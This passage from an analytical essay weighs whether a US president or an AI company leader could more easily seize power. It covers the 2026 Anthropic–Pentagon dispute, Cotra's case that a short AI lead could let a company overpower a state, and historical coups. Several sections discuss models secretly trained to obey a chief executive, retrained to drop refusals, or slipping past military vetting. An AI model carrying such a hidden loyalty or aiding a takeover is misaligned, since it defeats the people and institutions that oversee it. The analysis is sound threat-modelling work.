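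These measures mainly help outsiders see what companies are doing. They don't give a regulator the power to dismiss a chief executive, and a fine of $1 million is trivial for a company worth more than a trillion dollars. Whether the auditors would find a secret loyalty depends on whether anyone tells them to look for one. The state laws apply to developers, so they don't restrict how a president uses AI. The Accord may even worsen the imbalance, because it lets the White House see more of what the companies do without making the White House any more visible to others.

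Criminal law is a more serious threat to a company leader. Police arrested Sam Bankman-Fried a month after his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in 2022, and being its largest shareholder didn't protect him. A chief executive has no immunity like a president's. But federal prosecutors work for the president, who can also pardon anyone they convict, so a company leader with the president's support might have much less to fear from the law. In October 2025 Trump pardoned Changpeng Zhao, the founder of another exchange, Binance.

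### When fewer people need to know

A large illegal project is hard to hide because so many people have to help. Suppose 200 people must know about a plan, and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98%. If AI does most of the work and only ten people have to know, the chance falls to about 18%. These figures are invented, and real colleagues influence one another, but secrecy should be easier for both a president and a company leader when fewer people know.

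The AI systems that replace those people could report the plan if developers trained them to. But a thousand copies of one model will tend to make the same choice. That makes them a strong safeguard if the model reliably refuses illegal orders. But a plotter who can retrain the model can remove all thousand objectors at once, and more quietly than he could purge soldiers or engineers.

Employees of AI companies may lose their influence before soldiers do. Mowshowitz describes using AI to improve AI as Anthropic's core business plan, and its competitors have the same ambition. The 2023 letter from OpenAI's staff was frightening because the company would have been worth little without them. If AI could do their research, a chief executive could let them resign. Armies will probably take longer to automate, for the reasons Steckler gives, so a president would still need soldiers for some time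 after a company leader stopped needing researchers.

Formal checks would weaken too. Congress restrains a president partly by refusing to pay for staff, and cheap AI would let him do more with the money he already has. Company directors depend on employees to tell them what management hasn't. South Korea's legislators stopped martial law in three hours, which was fast enough because Yoon's soldiers needed time to move and some of them hesitated. Automated forces might leave a legislature much less time to meet.

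### Are elected leaders more accountable?

On paper, elected leaders are easier to stop or remove than AI company founders. A president faces voters, judges and legislators who don't work for him, and he has to do much of his work in public. Musk faces no comparable checks inside SpaceX.

But presidents can use their office to weaken the people who restrain them. They choose judges and generals, direct prosecutors and replace officials who refuse. In January 2025 Trump fired about 17 inspectors general, who investigate wrongdoing in federal agencies. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law, but didn't reinstate them. Leaders such as Hungary's Viktor Orbán have gone much further, and Graham and Svolik's results suggest that voters often won't punish a leader for weakening these restraints if they like his party. The Justice Department officials who threatened to resign in 2021 could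 stop Trump only because he hadn't already replaced them with people who would stay.

Company leaders also try to escape the checks on them. Two weeks after a Delaware judge struck down Musk's Tesla pay package in January 2024, SpaceX moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas. The AI industry also funded campaign groups in the 2026 midterms, though they did poorly, according to the publication Transformer. These are ordinary ways for companies to protect themselves, and they give company leaders far less control than the power to choose judges would.

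A founder with unbreakable control of his company is still subject to police and courts he doesn't control, while a president who defeats the courts and the legislature has no similar authority above him. Supervoting shares therefore greatly improve a founder's opportunity to seize power, because nobody inside the company can take the AI away from him, but they do little to help him succeed once the state has noticed. A president starts with more people watching him, and each one he removes improves both his opportunity and his chance of success.

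The state can restrain a founder only if it knows what he is doing and wants to stop him. If the company's AI were loyal to him and this loyalty were well hidden, officials would not know what he was doing. An alliance with the president could also keep them from acting, and the founder would then face very weak checks inside his company and little threat from outside it.

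## What does each control, and who prevailed when they clashed in 2026?

For most of 2026, the Trump administration and Anthropic fought over how the American military may use AI. The administration wanted Anthropic to drop two limits on the use of its models, and Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, refused. The dispute is the closest thing so far to a test of strength between a president and an AI company leader, though nobody tried to seize power.

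### What each has to fight with

A president's resources come with the office, and a company leader's come with the company. These are the main ones in the United States.

| Who | Resource | What he can do with it | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | Armed force | Close or occupy a company's buildings | The law restricts the use of troops at home, and soldiers can refuse |
| President | Intelligence agencies | Learn what a company is building | Spying on Americans usually requires a court order |
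| President | Emergency powers | Act without a new law from Congress | Courts can overrule him |
| President | Government purchasing | Drop a supplier | The supplier can sue |
| President | Defense Production Act | Make a company put government orders first | Unclear whether he can dictate how a model behaves |
| President | Prosecution | Have executives investigated and charged | Judges and juries decide the case |
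| Company leader | Model weights | Decide how a model behaves and who may use it | He can't recall copies that customers hold on their own systems |
| Company leader | Computing power | Run many copies of a model at once | The chips are often rented, and the police can reach them |
| Company leader | Scarce researchers | Improve the models | They can leave for a rival |
| Company leader | Unreleased models | Use better AI than the public or the state has | Rivals may be only months behind |
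| Company leader | Money | Pay for chips, lawyers and lobbyists | Small beside a federal budget of about $7 trillion a year |

The president's legal powers are broad, but their limits are uncertain. The Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, has counted more than 120 laws that give a president extra powers once he declares a national emergency. Congress can vote to end the emergency, but he can veto that vote. Courts have sometimes stopped presidents. In 1952 Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and within two months the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do it.

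The Defense Production Act dates from the same war. It lets a president make companies serve the government before their other customers, and anyone who wilfully refuses can go to prison for up to a year. Presidents have mostly used it for physical goods. Apparently no court has decided whether a president could use it to obtain an AI model without the developer's usual restrictions, let alone to make the developer retrain one.

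A company leader has little comparable power to use against a president. He can sue, complain in public, or refuse to sell. His resources protect him mainly because the state would struggle to replace them. If the government seized his data centres, it would have the weights and the chips, but it would need people who can run the model and build the next one, and those people could resign.

Unreleased models are the exception, because a company leader could use one to improve his position for months before the government understood what the model could do.

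### How a lead of a few months could become decisive

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra (2026) described how such a lead might let a company overpower a state. She starts from the claim that people will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI. Developers already use it to find and patch software flaws because other AI systems can find so many. Auditors may need it to catch AI-assisted fraud, and police may need it to stop assassins who use drones. Eventually, she thinks, every military would depend on AI to defend against other countries' AI.

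In June 2026, when Cotra was writing, this did not make any single company indispensable, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of one another for about two years and their products were fairly interchangeable. But she argues that a lead of a few months could matter far more once AI greatly accelerates AI research.

Suppose one company is three months ahead when its AI becomes good enough to make research ten times as fast. By the time the second company reaches that point, three months later, the leader has made thirty months of progress at the old pace. The second company then speeds up as well and may stay three months behind on the calendar, but its models lag by what would once have been two and a half years of progress. With a fiftyfold speed-up, the gap would equal more than twelve years of progress at the old pace. If research only doubled in speed, the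 gap would equal six months, which is useful but far too little to overpower a country.

At that point, Cotra suggests, ordinary institutions and rival AI systems might be unable to defend anyone against the leading company's AI. The state could buy that AI and become wholly dependent on one supplier. If the company had trained the model to obey its chief executive, the government would in effect be full of foreign double agents. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

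This requires a large and sudden speed-up, as Cotra acknowledges. It also requires that rivals not catch up by hiring the leader's researchers or stealing its weights. The company has to turn better designs into working weapons, which takes factories, materials and tests that outsiders could notice, and this seems the least certain step. The state also has to leave the company alone throughout. Linch, one of Cotra's readers, thought the government was much more likely to partly or fully nationalise AI companies, and that the executive branch would then have a great deal of control over what the models are trained to value.

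Cotra doubts that governments could keep several companies equally advanced. It would be hard to arrange, and a closer race would leave each company less time to make its AI safe. She is more interested in requiring companies to sell outsiders any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with an independent body checking that they comply. The first rule would end a company's exclusive access to its best AI, but it could also force companies to sell models like Anthropic's Mythos, which they have most reason to hold back.

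### From a $200 million contract to a blacklist

Anthropic and the Pentagon started on good terms. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

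Anthropic had relaxed its usual rules for this work. The military could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI alone decides to kill. Both limits were only contract terms. Anthropic couldn't see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

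In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Amodei told officials that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that lawmakers had not anticipated. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

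The Pentagon and Anthropic also quarrelled over a real operation. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, the Pentagon learned that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Under Secretary Emil Michael later wrote that this raised "material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to what the military had done.

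Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said that other suppliers had never raised concerns like Anthropic's. Then he gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk, a label Congress created to keep sabotaged technology out of government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the limits. Threatening both was odd, since the first treats the company as a danger and the second as essential.

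Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He warned that he would use "the Full Power of the Presidency", with civil and criminal consequences, if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same day.

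The Treasury, the State Department and several other agencies obeyed within days and began removing Claude. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and the company feared that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

Yet the administration kept dealing with Anthropic. Hegseth formally designated the company a risk on 3 March under two laws, and the next morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April, after Anthropic announced Mythos, senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it. According to news reports that month, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model.

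### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic had to sue twice because Hegseth acted under two laws, and challenges under each go to a different court. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco suspended Trump's ban and Hegseth's orders under the first law. She ruled them unlawful on 27 August.

Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which violates the First Amendment, and had given the company no proper chance to respond. She also found that the designation didn't fit the law Hegseth had used, which covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. The law also didn't allow him to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Lin stressed that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from someone else. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional authority.

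The Pentagon didn't change its position. A week later, Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the administration did not fully agree about Anthropic.

The second case went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which in April refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court reasoned that a suspension would have judges managing how the military obtained vital AI during an active conflict, whereas the risk to Anthropic was financial and fairly contained. On 25 September the court upheld the designation, two to one.

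The 2018 law in this case is broader. It covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it so as to deny its function. Anthropic argued that Congress meant hostile actors, but Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the law requires no bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something. On that reading, a supplier with good motives can still be a risk because of what it does. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, considers the precedent troubling for every company that sells technology to the government.

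The two rulings are compatible on what each law covers, and Katsas said that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. But the judges disagree about why the government acted. Reason's *Anthropic's “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces Katsas's argument from the timing. He argued that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, that the Pentagon had responded by giving it a large contract, and that the Pentagon acted against it only after it rejected a contract term. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the same history, because the two limits had been in force for two years before anyone called Anthropic a security risk, and officials began to do so only after the dispute became public.

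The dates can't show whether the government punished the company for rejecting the term or for criticising the government's position, because Amodei did both in a single public statement the day before the punishment. Hegseth's announcement also mentioned both, complaining about the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric" and the access it had denied him.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open that month,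 and the designation remained in force.

### The government's case

The government had a better argument than Trump's and Hegseth's posts suggest. A military needs to know that its equipment will work, and Anthropic decides in training what Claude will and won't do. The company said it had no back door or remote kill switch, and Lin found that the government hadn't rebutted its evidence. Katsas accepted that but thought it didn't resolve the problem, because the Pentagon can't keep using an old model forever. Each time it upgrades, it takes on whatever behaviour Anthropic has trained into the new one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes him describing the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models might shut down unexpectedly and make important operations fail.

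The judges also worried about how hard these models are to understand. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The Pentagon also objected to how Anthropic proposed to handle exceptions. Michael testified that at a meeting in December 2025, the company's leaders said the military would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the two limits.

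In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, defended the Pentagon after its defeat in August. He agreed with Lin that the words "national security" shouldn't end judicial review, and that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thought she gave too little weight to the uncertainty that follows when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

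The Pentagon's lawyers argued that, whatever the contract said, Anthropic might secretly alter a future model to reflect the company's own moral and policy judgements, which is close to what Forethought calls a secret loyalty. The concern is serious, and a promise not to install a kill switch doesn't address it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers test every new version of Claude before using it, and Lin noted that the government never explained why those tests would miss such a change. Forethought's doubts about military vetting suggest that they might.

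But the same fear applies to every AI supplier. The government conceded in Lin's court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other black-box model, so its only remaining argument was that it distrusted the company. Blacklisting a firm for openly refusing two uses is a poor way to find hidden loyalties, because a company that planned to betray the military would presumably have accepted any terms Hegseth proposed.

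### Who should decide?

The dispute started a wider argument about whether a company should be able to refuse an elected government. In March, Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, described the main criticisms of Anthropic and replied to them.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argued that Anthropic had misunderstood its position. Amodei himself has compared advances in AI to nuclear weapons. If AI is that powerful, Thompson reasoned, anyone building it is creating a power that could rival the American military, and no government will tolerate that. In his view, Anthropic could either accept a subordinate position or expect the state to try to destroy it.

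This prediction is plausible, and if it is right, a company leader will find it very hard to attempt a takeover. Wiblin agreed that powerful governments often behave like this, but thought Thompson had slipped from predicting that behaviour to excusing it. He also doubted that the theory explained this case. He argued that a government that feared private superweapons would have proposed laws for the whole industry, but this one punished the company that had done most to warn it and left alone competitors that offered the military looser contract terms. Wiblin thought Anthropic might well win in court and would probably get an early order blocking the measures. Lin issued one the day after Wiblin recorded the episode.

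Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, asked whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. He pointed out that even a rule against targeting innocent civilians requires someone to decide who counts as a civilian and what counts as targeting. If the rule is in a supplier's contract, the supplier gets a say in those decisions, although nobody elected it.

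Wiblin thought this justified ending the contract and finding a more accommodating supplier, but not threatening the company's ability to do business at all. He argued that democracy doesn't require people to work on whatever the government wants. A far-sighted defence secretary might welcome such limits, because a less scrupulous successor would inherit them. Wiblin cited a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support companies restricting military use of their AI as to say the military should use it however it wants.

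Luckey also argues as if the executive branch were the whole elected government. Congress could have passed a law on autonomous weapons or AI surveillance, in which case neither Hegseth nor Amodei would have had the final say. "All lawful uses" is a weaker limit than it sounds, because it allows almost anything the law doesn't address, and the first people to decide what is lawful are usually lawyers who work for the president.

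Some people who normally agreed with the administration on AI sided with Anthropic. The best known was Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House. He thought the Pentagon was entitled to cancel a contract whose terms it disliked, but he objected to its also trying to ruin the company. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, he and others filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did a group of employees at OpenAI and Google. An analysis in Lawfare likewise argued that the government doesn't need extraordinary powers to stop using a supplier.

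In her dissent, the third appeals judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, warned that under the majority's reading, whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk being declared a national security threat as well (Bot Mutiny quotes the passage). Her warning fits Tom Davidson's suggestion that competition between AI companies could make it easier for a president to demand AI without guardrails. After Anthropic refused, Hegseth had another supplier within a day.

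### Who came out ahead

By December 2026 the administration had won the part of the fight that concerned its own systems. The Pentagon could exclude Claude and was no longer bound by Anthropic's limits when it used other companies' AI. Any remaining restraint depended on the law and on terms like the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal, which Amodei dismissed in a leaked memo as "safety theater".

The administration failed to change Anthropic's position. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, and Lin blocked the orders that would have harmed the company most. Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of more than $1 trillion, while one of the two designations was still in force.

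So the state was stronger, but it could not do whatever it liked. The president could threaten Anthropic with ruin in an afternoon, while Anthropic could only refuse to sell him something he could get elsewhere. A judge did more to protect the company than its chips or researchers did, although Mythos probably helped by giving other agencies a reason to stay on good terms with it. The courts' protection would be much weaker under a president who ignored their orders, and no court would help a company leader attempting a coup.

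### Why much more capable AI could change the result

Hegseth could do without Claude because other companies had models nearly as good. Dropping a supplier does a state more harm the further that supplier's best AI is ahead of the best AI anyone else will sell. In February 2026 the gap was a few months of ordinary progress. If a lead of a few months came to equal years of ordinary progress, as Cotra expects it might, a government that blacklisted the leading company would be exposed to any country or criminal with something better. The administration's interest in Mythos, only weeks after Trump had said the government didn't need Anthropic, suggests how quickly a better model can change a government's attitude.

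A government in that position might give in, or it might take over the company. Automating AI research could make a takeover easier, because today the state would need the company's researchers, who could refuse to work for it. If the AI could do the research, soldiers who captured the data centres would have nearly everything needed to continue it. The company's leader would then lose one of his main protections against the state at about the time his AI became worth seizing.

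He would keep an advantage if he acted first. A model trained to obey him might not obey the officials who captured it. The state would also have to realise in time that it needed to act, which would be hard if the company kept its best models to itself. But a president could use the same period to put obedient AI from more willing companies into the armed forces, so better AI could strengthen the president too. Much depends on whether one company pulls far ahead. If several stay close, the president can keep playing them off against one another, as Hegseth did.

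### What the fight says about their intentions

Neither side's behaviour is more than weak evidence of who would seize power. An aspiring autocrat would certainly want to remove limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons and make an example of the first company that resisted, but so might an official who sincerely believed that suppliers shouldn't tell soldiers how to fight. Lin's finding of unlawful retaliation is evidence that the administration was willing to misuse its power against a critic. Trying to take over the country would be far more extreme, and the appeals court didn't accept that it was retaliation. The government also fought the case through appeals, as an administration that respects the courts would, though it had little to gain by defying them over a software contract.

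Amodei's refusal is ambiguous too. He risked billions of dollars to keep two limits that would make it harder for a president to use Claude against Americans. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier, which someone trying to gain control of the military would be unlikely to do. But the limits applied only to the government's use of Claude, not to what Anthropic's leaders could do with their own best models. The dispute never gave Amodei a chance to take power with those models, so it doesn't show whether he would have refused one.

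## What does history show about takeovers by incumbents and by companies?

The Pentagon dispute is a single case, and neither side in it tried to take over the country. Elected leaders have taken over their countries often enough for political scientists to count the cases, while company leaders almost never have. This may be because company leaders are less inclined to seize power, or only because very few of them have ever had an army.

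### Counting coups and takeovers

In *The hunt for stable democracy*, Svolik (2014) counted 90 democratic breakdowns between 1789 and 2008. In 55 of them, the armed or security forces removed the government. In 27, an elected leader ended democracy from within, most often by abolishing or manipulating elections, as Adolf Hitler, Vladimir Putin and Hugo Chávez did. Civil wars and popular uprisings caused the other eight.

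*Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014), the journal article behind those figures, examines whether a democracy's risk of breakdown drops for good after a certain age. Svolik found that the yearly risk of a military coup falls from 1 in 33 to 1 in 200 once a democracy has survived for about two decades. He found no such drop for takeovers by incumbents. The age of American democracy is therefore little reassurance against a takeover by a president, even though it is a good reason not to worry about a military coup.

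Takeovers by incumbents were also more common in new democracies with presidential constitutions or abundant natural resources. The link with resources could matter for AI if Forethought is right that a state that depends on taxes from AI companies would resemble one that depends on oil.

Most other datasets count coups, which can make elected leaders look safer than they are. *Leadership Transitions and Survival* explains that the standard definition of a coup requires the sitting leader to be the target, which excludes a president who overthrows his own constitution. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* lists 1,161 coup events worldwide, of which 472 succeeded. In *Varieties of Coups D'état*, Chin, Carter and Wright (2021) introduced the Colpus dataset, which sorts coups since the Second World War by who carried them out and what they wanted. Both datasets include coups against dictators,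 so dividing their totals by the number of democracies would give a meaningless rate.

*Incumbent takeovers* (Baturo and Tolstrup, 2023) counts cases that coup datasets tend to miss, in which leaders expand their own power, for instance by closing a parliament or evading a term limit. It covers democracies and dictatorships together because a slow takeover can turn a democracy into a dictatorship, as it did in Chávez's Venezuela. The list is a poor basis for estimating the rate of takeovers by elected leaders, because it includes dictators who expanded their power and because a leader can evade a term limit without ending democracy.

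In *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016), the political scientist Nancy Bermeo argued that sudden seizures of power had become rarer since the Cold War. One example is Peru in 1992, when President Alberto Fujimori sent troops to close Congress. Executive aggrandisement, her term for backsliding led by an elected leader, had become more common, usually through a vote in parliament, a referendum or a court ruling. Bermeo didn't estimate how often this kind of backsliding happens.

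### A rough yearly rate

The newest figures are in *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), from V-Dem, a research institute in Gothenburg that asks thousands of experts to score countries. The world had 87 democracies at the end of 2025, down from a peak of 95 in 2016. Government was becoming more autocratic in 44 countries. Of these, 28 were democracies when the decline began, and 15 of those 28 no longer are. Nord and colleagues write that the typical process over the past 25 years has been executive aggrandisement, in which elected leaders weaken the checks on their own power.

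These numbers allow a rough calculation. Most of the declines began after 2008, and there were about 91 democracies in a typical year from 2009 to 2025, or roughly 1,550 years of democracy in total. Fifteen breakdowns in that time come to about 1% a year. But soldiers ended democracy in some of those countries, such as Burkina Faso and Niger. Elected leaders were clearly responsible in at least seven: El Salvador, Georgia, Hungary, India, Indonesia, Mexico and Serbia. For them the sum is

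7 ÷ (91 × 17) ≈ 0.45% a year

This estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out countries such as Türkiye, where the decline has already ended in a stable autocracy. A fair guess is that elected leaders end 0.5% to 1% of democracies each year, or 5% to 10% over a decade.

The guess depends on the judgments of V-Dem's experts. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Andrew Little and Anne Meng looked at facts that are easier to check, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline. They suggested that the experts might have become more pessimistic. V-Dem's threshold is also well short of dictatorship. It has classed India as an autocracy since 2017, but Narendra Modi's party lost its parliamentary majority in the 2024 election. The rate therefore describes something milder than the seizures that worry Forethought, in which nobody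 can vote the leader out.

### How Viktor Orbán weakened the checks in Hungary

Hungary had been a liberal democracy for two decades when Orbán's party, Fidesz, won the 2010 election. BTI, a project that rates governments around the world, attributes the victory to anger over the financial crisis and the previous government. Fidesz received 53% of the vote and two-thirds of the seats, enough to change the constitution without other parties' support.

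| Year | What Fidesz did | Check it weakened |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Took control of nominations to the Constitutional Court and stopped it reviewing most laws on taxes and the budget | Constitutional Court |
| 2010 | Created a media regulator and filled it with its own nominees for nine years | Press |
| 2010 | Made Péter Polt, a former party member, chief prosecutor | Corruption cases |
| 2011 | Passed a new constitution without opposition votes | All of them |
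| 2011 | Redrew the electoral districts and changed the voting system to favour the largest party | Elections |
| 2012 | Lowered judges' retirement age from 70 to 62, forcing out more than 200 | Ordinary courts |
| 2013 | Barred the Constitutional Court from reviewing the content of constitutional amendments | Constitutional Court |
| 2018 | Exempted from competition law a foundation to which friendly owners had given more than 400 news outlets | Private media |
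| 2023 | Set up a Sovereignty Protection Office to investigate critics with foreign funding | Charities and journalists |

The order of the changes helped Orbán, because Fidesz weakened the Constitutional Court, the body best placed to strike down the later ones, within months. Under new voting rules, Fidesz kept its two-thirds majority in the 2014 election with only 45% of the vote. Orbán used no soldiers, and parliament voted for nearly all of the changes. V-Dem has classed Hungary as an autocracy since 2018. On its scale of liberal democracy, which runs from 0 to 1, Hungary fell by 0.45 between 2009 and 2025, more than any other country still in decline.

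Orbán still had to win elections, and on 12 April 2026 he lost one. He had designed the electoral system to exaggerate his own victories, but this time it gave Péter Magyar's party, Tisza, 70% of the seats for 54% of the vote. *Magyar's Constitutional Moment* (Sadurski, 2026) points out that this was almost the reverse of the 2022 result, when Orbán's party, Fidesz, won 68% of the seats with 54% of the vote.

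Magyar has used his majority quickly. In June parliament limited prime ministers to eight years in office, which bars Orbán from returning (South China Morning Post, *Hungarian parliament rules out Orban return with 8-year limit for PMs*, 2026). The government also closed the Sovereignty Protection Office and suspended the news service of public television and radio. On 13 July parliament passed a constitutional amendment aimed at removing the president, Tamás Sulyok, whom it had elected under Orbán. It passed 139 to six, with Fidesz boycotting the session (ABC News, *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president*, 2026). Sulyok signed it five days later, and his term ended the next day (Pester Lloyd, *Sulyok unterzeichnet seine eigene Absetzung*, 2026).

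The same amendment makes Constitutional Court judges retire at 70, according to New Vision's *Hungary approves constitutional amendment allowing president's removal* (2026). Polt, who had become the court's president, was over 70. Orbán had also removed judges by changing their retirement age, and the resemblance troubles even people who wanted Orbán out of power. Jaraczewski (2026), in *Magyar's Rule of Law Chainsaw Risks Cutting Down the Roots*, calls the dismissals of Sulyok and Polt perilous but necessary. Sadurski worries that Magyar is using Fidesz's own methods against it.

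*Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?* (2026) warns that the new government has inherited compromised institutions and little money. Carothers was more optimistic that September in *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?* (2026), and thought the government was rebuilding democracy with conviction despite some stumbles. Magyar now has the same opportunity Orbán had in 2010, but encouragingly, the eight-year limit applies to him too.

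Orbán lost power because he couldn't control how people voted. AI would have been of limited use to him in 2010, when he could get what he wanted from parliament. It might have been much more useful in 2026, when he needed to find and discourage his opponents.

### Companies with armies

The East India Company is the clearest example of a company that ruled a country. In 1757 Robert Clive, one of its employees, defeated the ruler of Bengal at Plassey with about 3,000 men, after conspiring with the ruler's general. Eight years later the Mughal emperor gave the Company the right to collect Bengal's taxes, and it used the money to conquer more of India. By the early nineteenth century it had an army of around 200,000 soldiers, most of them Indian.

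The East India Company did most of the fighting and governing itself, but it depended on soldiers who could turn against it and on a British state that could abolish it. Its monopoly on trade with Asia came from a royal charter, and royal warships and soldiers helped Clive in Bengal. Parliament lent it money in 1773 to save it from bankruptcy, and demanded more control in return. In 1857 many of the Company's Indian soldiers rebelled. Britain sent its own troops to defeat them, and in 1858 Parliament took over the government of India. The Company's conquests also weren't part of a founder's plan. Its directors in London often objected to them because of the cost, and learned of them months later.

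Cecil Rhodes came closer to attempting a corporate coup. In 1895 he was both the elected prime minister of the Cape Colony and the head of the British South Africa Company, which had its own police. He tried to overthrow the government of the neighbouring Transvaal republic by secretly arranging for about 500 men, mostly company police, to invade and join an uprising in Johannesburg. The uprising never properly started, the invaders surrendered within days, and Rhodes had to resign as prime minister. Joseph Chamberlain, the British minister for the colonies, probably knew something of the plan. Because Rhodes held both positions, the raid doesn't show whether elected leaders or company heads are more dangerous.

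The 1954 coup in Guatemala is often blamed on the United Fruit Company, an American banana grower and the country's largest landowner. President Jacobo Árbenz had taken much of its unused land and offered compensation based on the low value the company had declared for tax purposes. United Fruit lobbied Washington and paid for a publicity campaign portraying Árbenz as a communist.

The American government carried out the coup in Guatemala. The CIA paid and trained a few hundred Guatemalan exiles, broadcast radio reports that exaggerated their strength, and supplied planes to bomb the capital. Guatemalan officers feared an American invasion and wouldn't fight for President Árbenz, who resigned. Historians disagree about how much United Fruit's lobbying mattered. In *Bitter Fruit* (1982), Stephen Schlesinger and Stephen Kinzer gave it a large role, whereas Piero Gleijeses argued in *Shattered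 Hope* (1991) that Washington's fear of communism would have been enough to cause the coup. Days after Árbenz fell, the US Justice Department sued United Fruit for monopolising the banana trade, which is hard to explain if the company controlled American policy. No one at United Fruit took charge of Guatemala. A company leader today could similarly gain from persuading a president to act, without holding power himself.

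In June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin turned his mercenary company, Wagner, against the Russian state that had funded it. The government had given Wagner about $1 billion in the previous year, according to Putin, and let it recruit tens of thousands of prisoners for the war in Ukraine. When the Defence Ministry ordered Wagner's fighters to sign contracts with it, Prigozhin seized a military headquarters in the city of Rostov-on-Don and sent a column towards Moscow, which got within about 200 kilometres of the capital. Most Russian units neither joined him nor tried very hard to stop him. This is roughly how Naunihal Singh's account of coups would lead us to expect soldiers to behave when nobody knows who will win. Prigozhin gave up within about a day and died two months later when his plane crashed.

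Prigozhin planned and led the Wagner mutiny himself, but the state had provided the money, the weapons and many of the men. He said he wanted to remove the military's leaders, not Putin. Russia wasn't a democracy, so the mutiny is weak evidence of how a company would fare against an elected government.

Not every company with an army has used it this way. Executive Outcomes, a South African mercenary firm, probably had the most effective force in Sierra Leone in 1996. It left when the government ended its contract, and a few months later the country's own soldiers overthrew the president. Company leaders with armies have behaved very differently from one another, and there have been too few of them to say what a typical one would do.

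### Business owners who won office

A more common way for a business owner to gain power is to win an election. Silvio Berlusconi owned Italy's three largest private television channels when he entered politics in January 1994, and he was prime minister by May. *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV* (2019), by Ruben Durante, Paolo Pinotti and Andrea Tesei, compared places that received his channels early, when the channels showed light entertainment and almost no news, with places that got them later. His party won about one percentage point more of the vote in the early places, and the difference lasted for five elections.

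As prime minister, Berlusconi passed a law protecting himself from prosecution, and the Constitutional Court struck it down in 2009. He left after losing the 2006 election, returned in 2008, and resigned during the 2011 debt crisis. Italy's checks on executive power survived his time in office, even though he had more influence over television than any other leader in western Europe.

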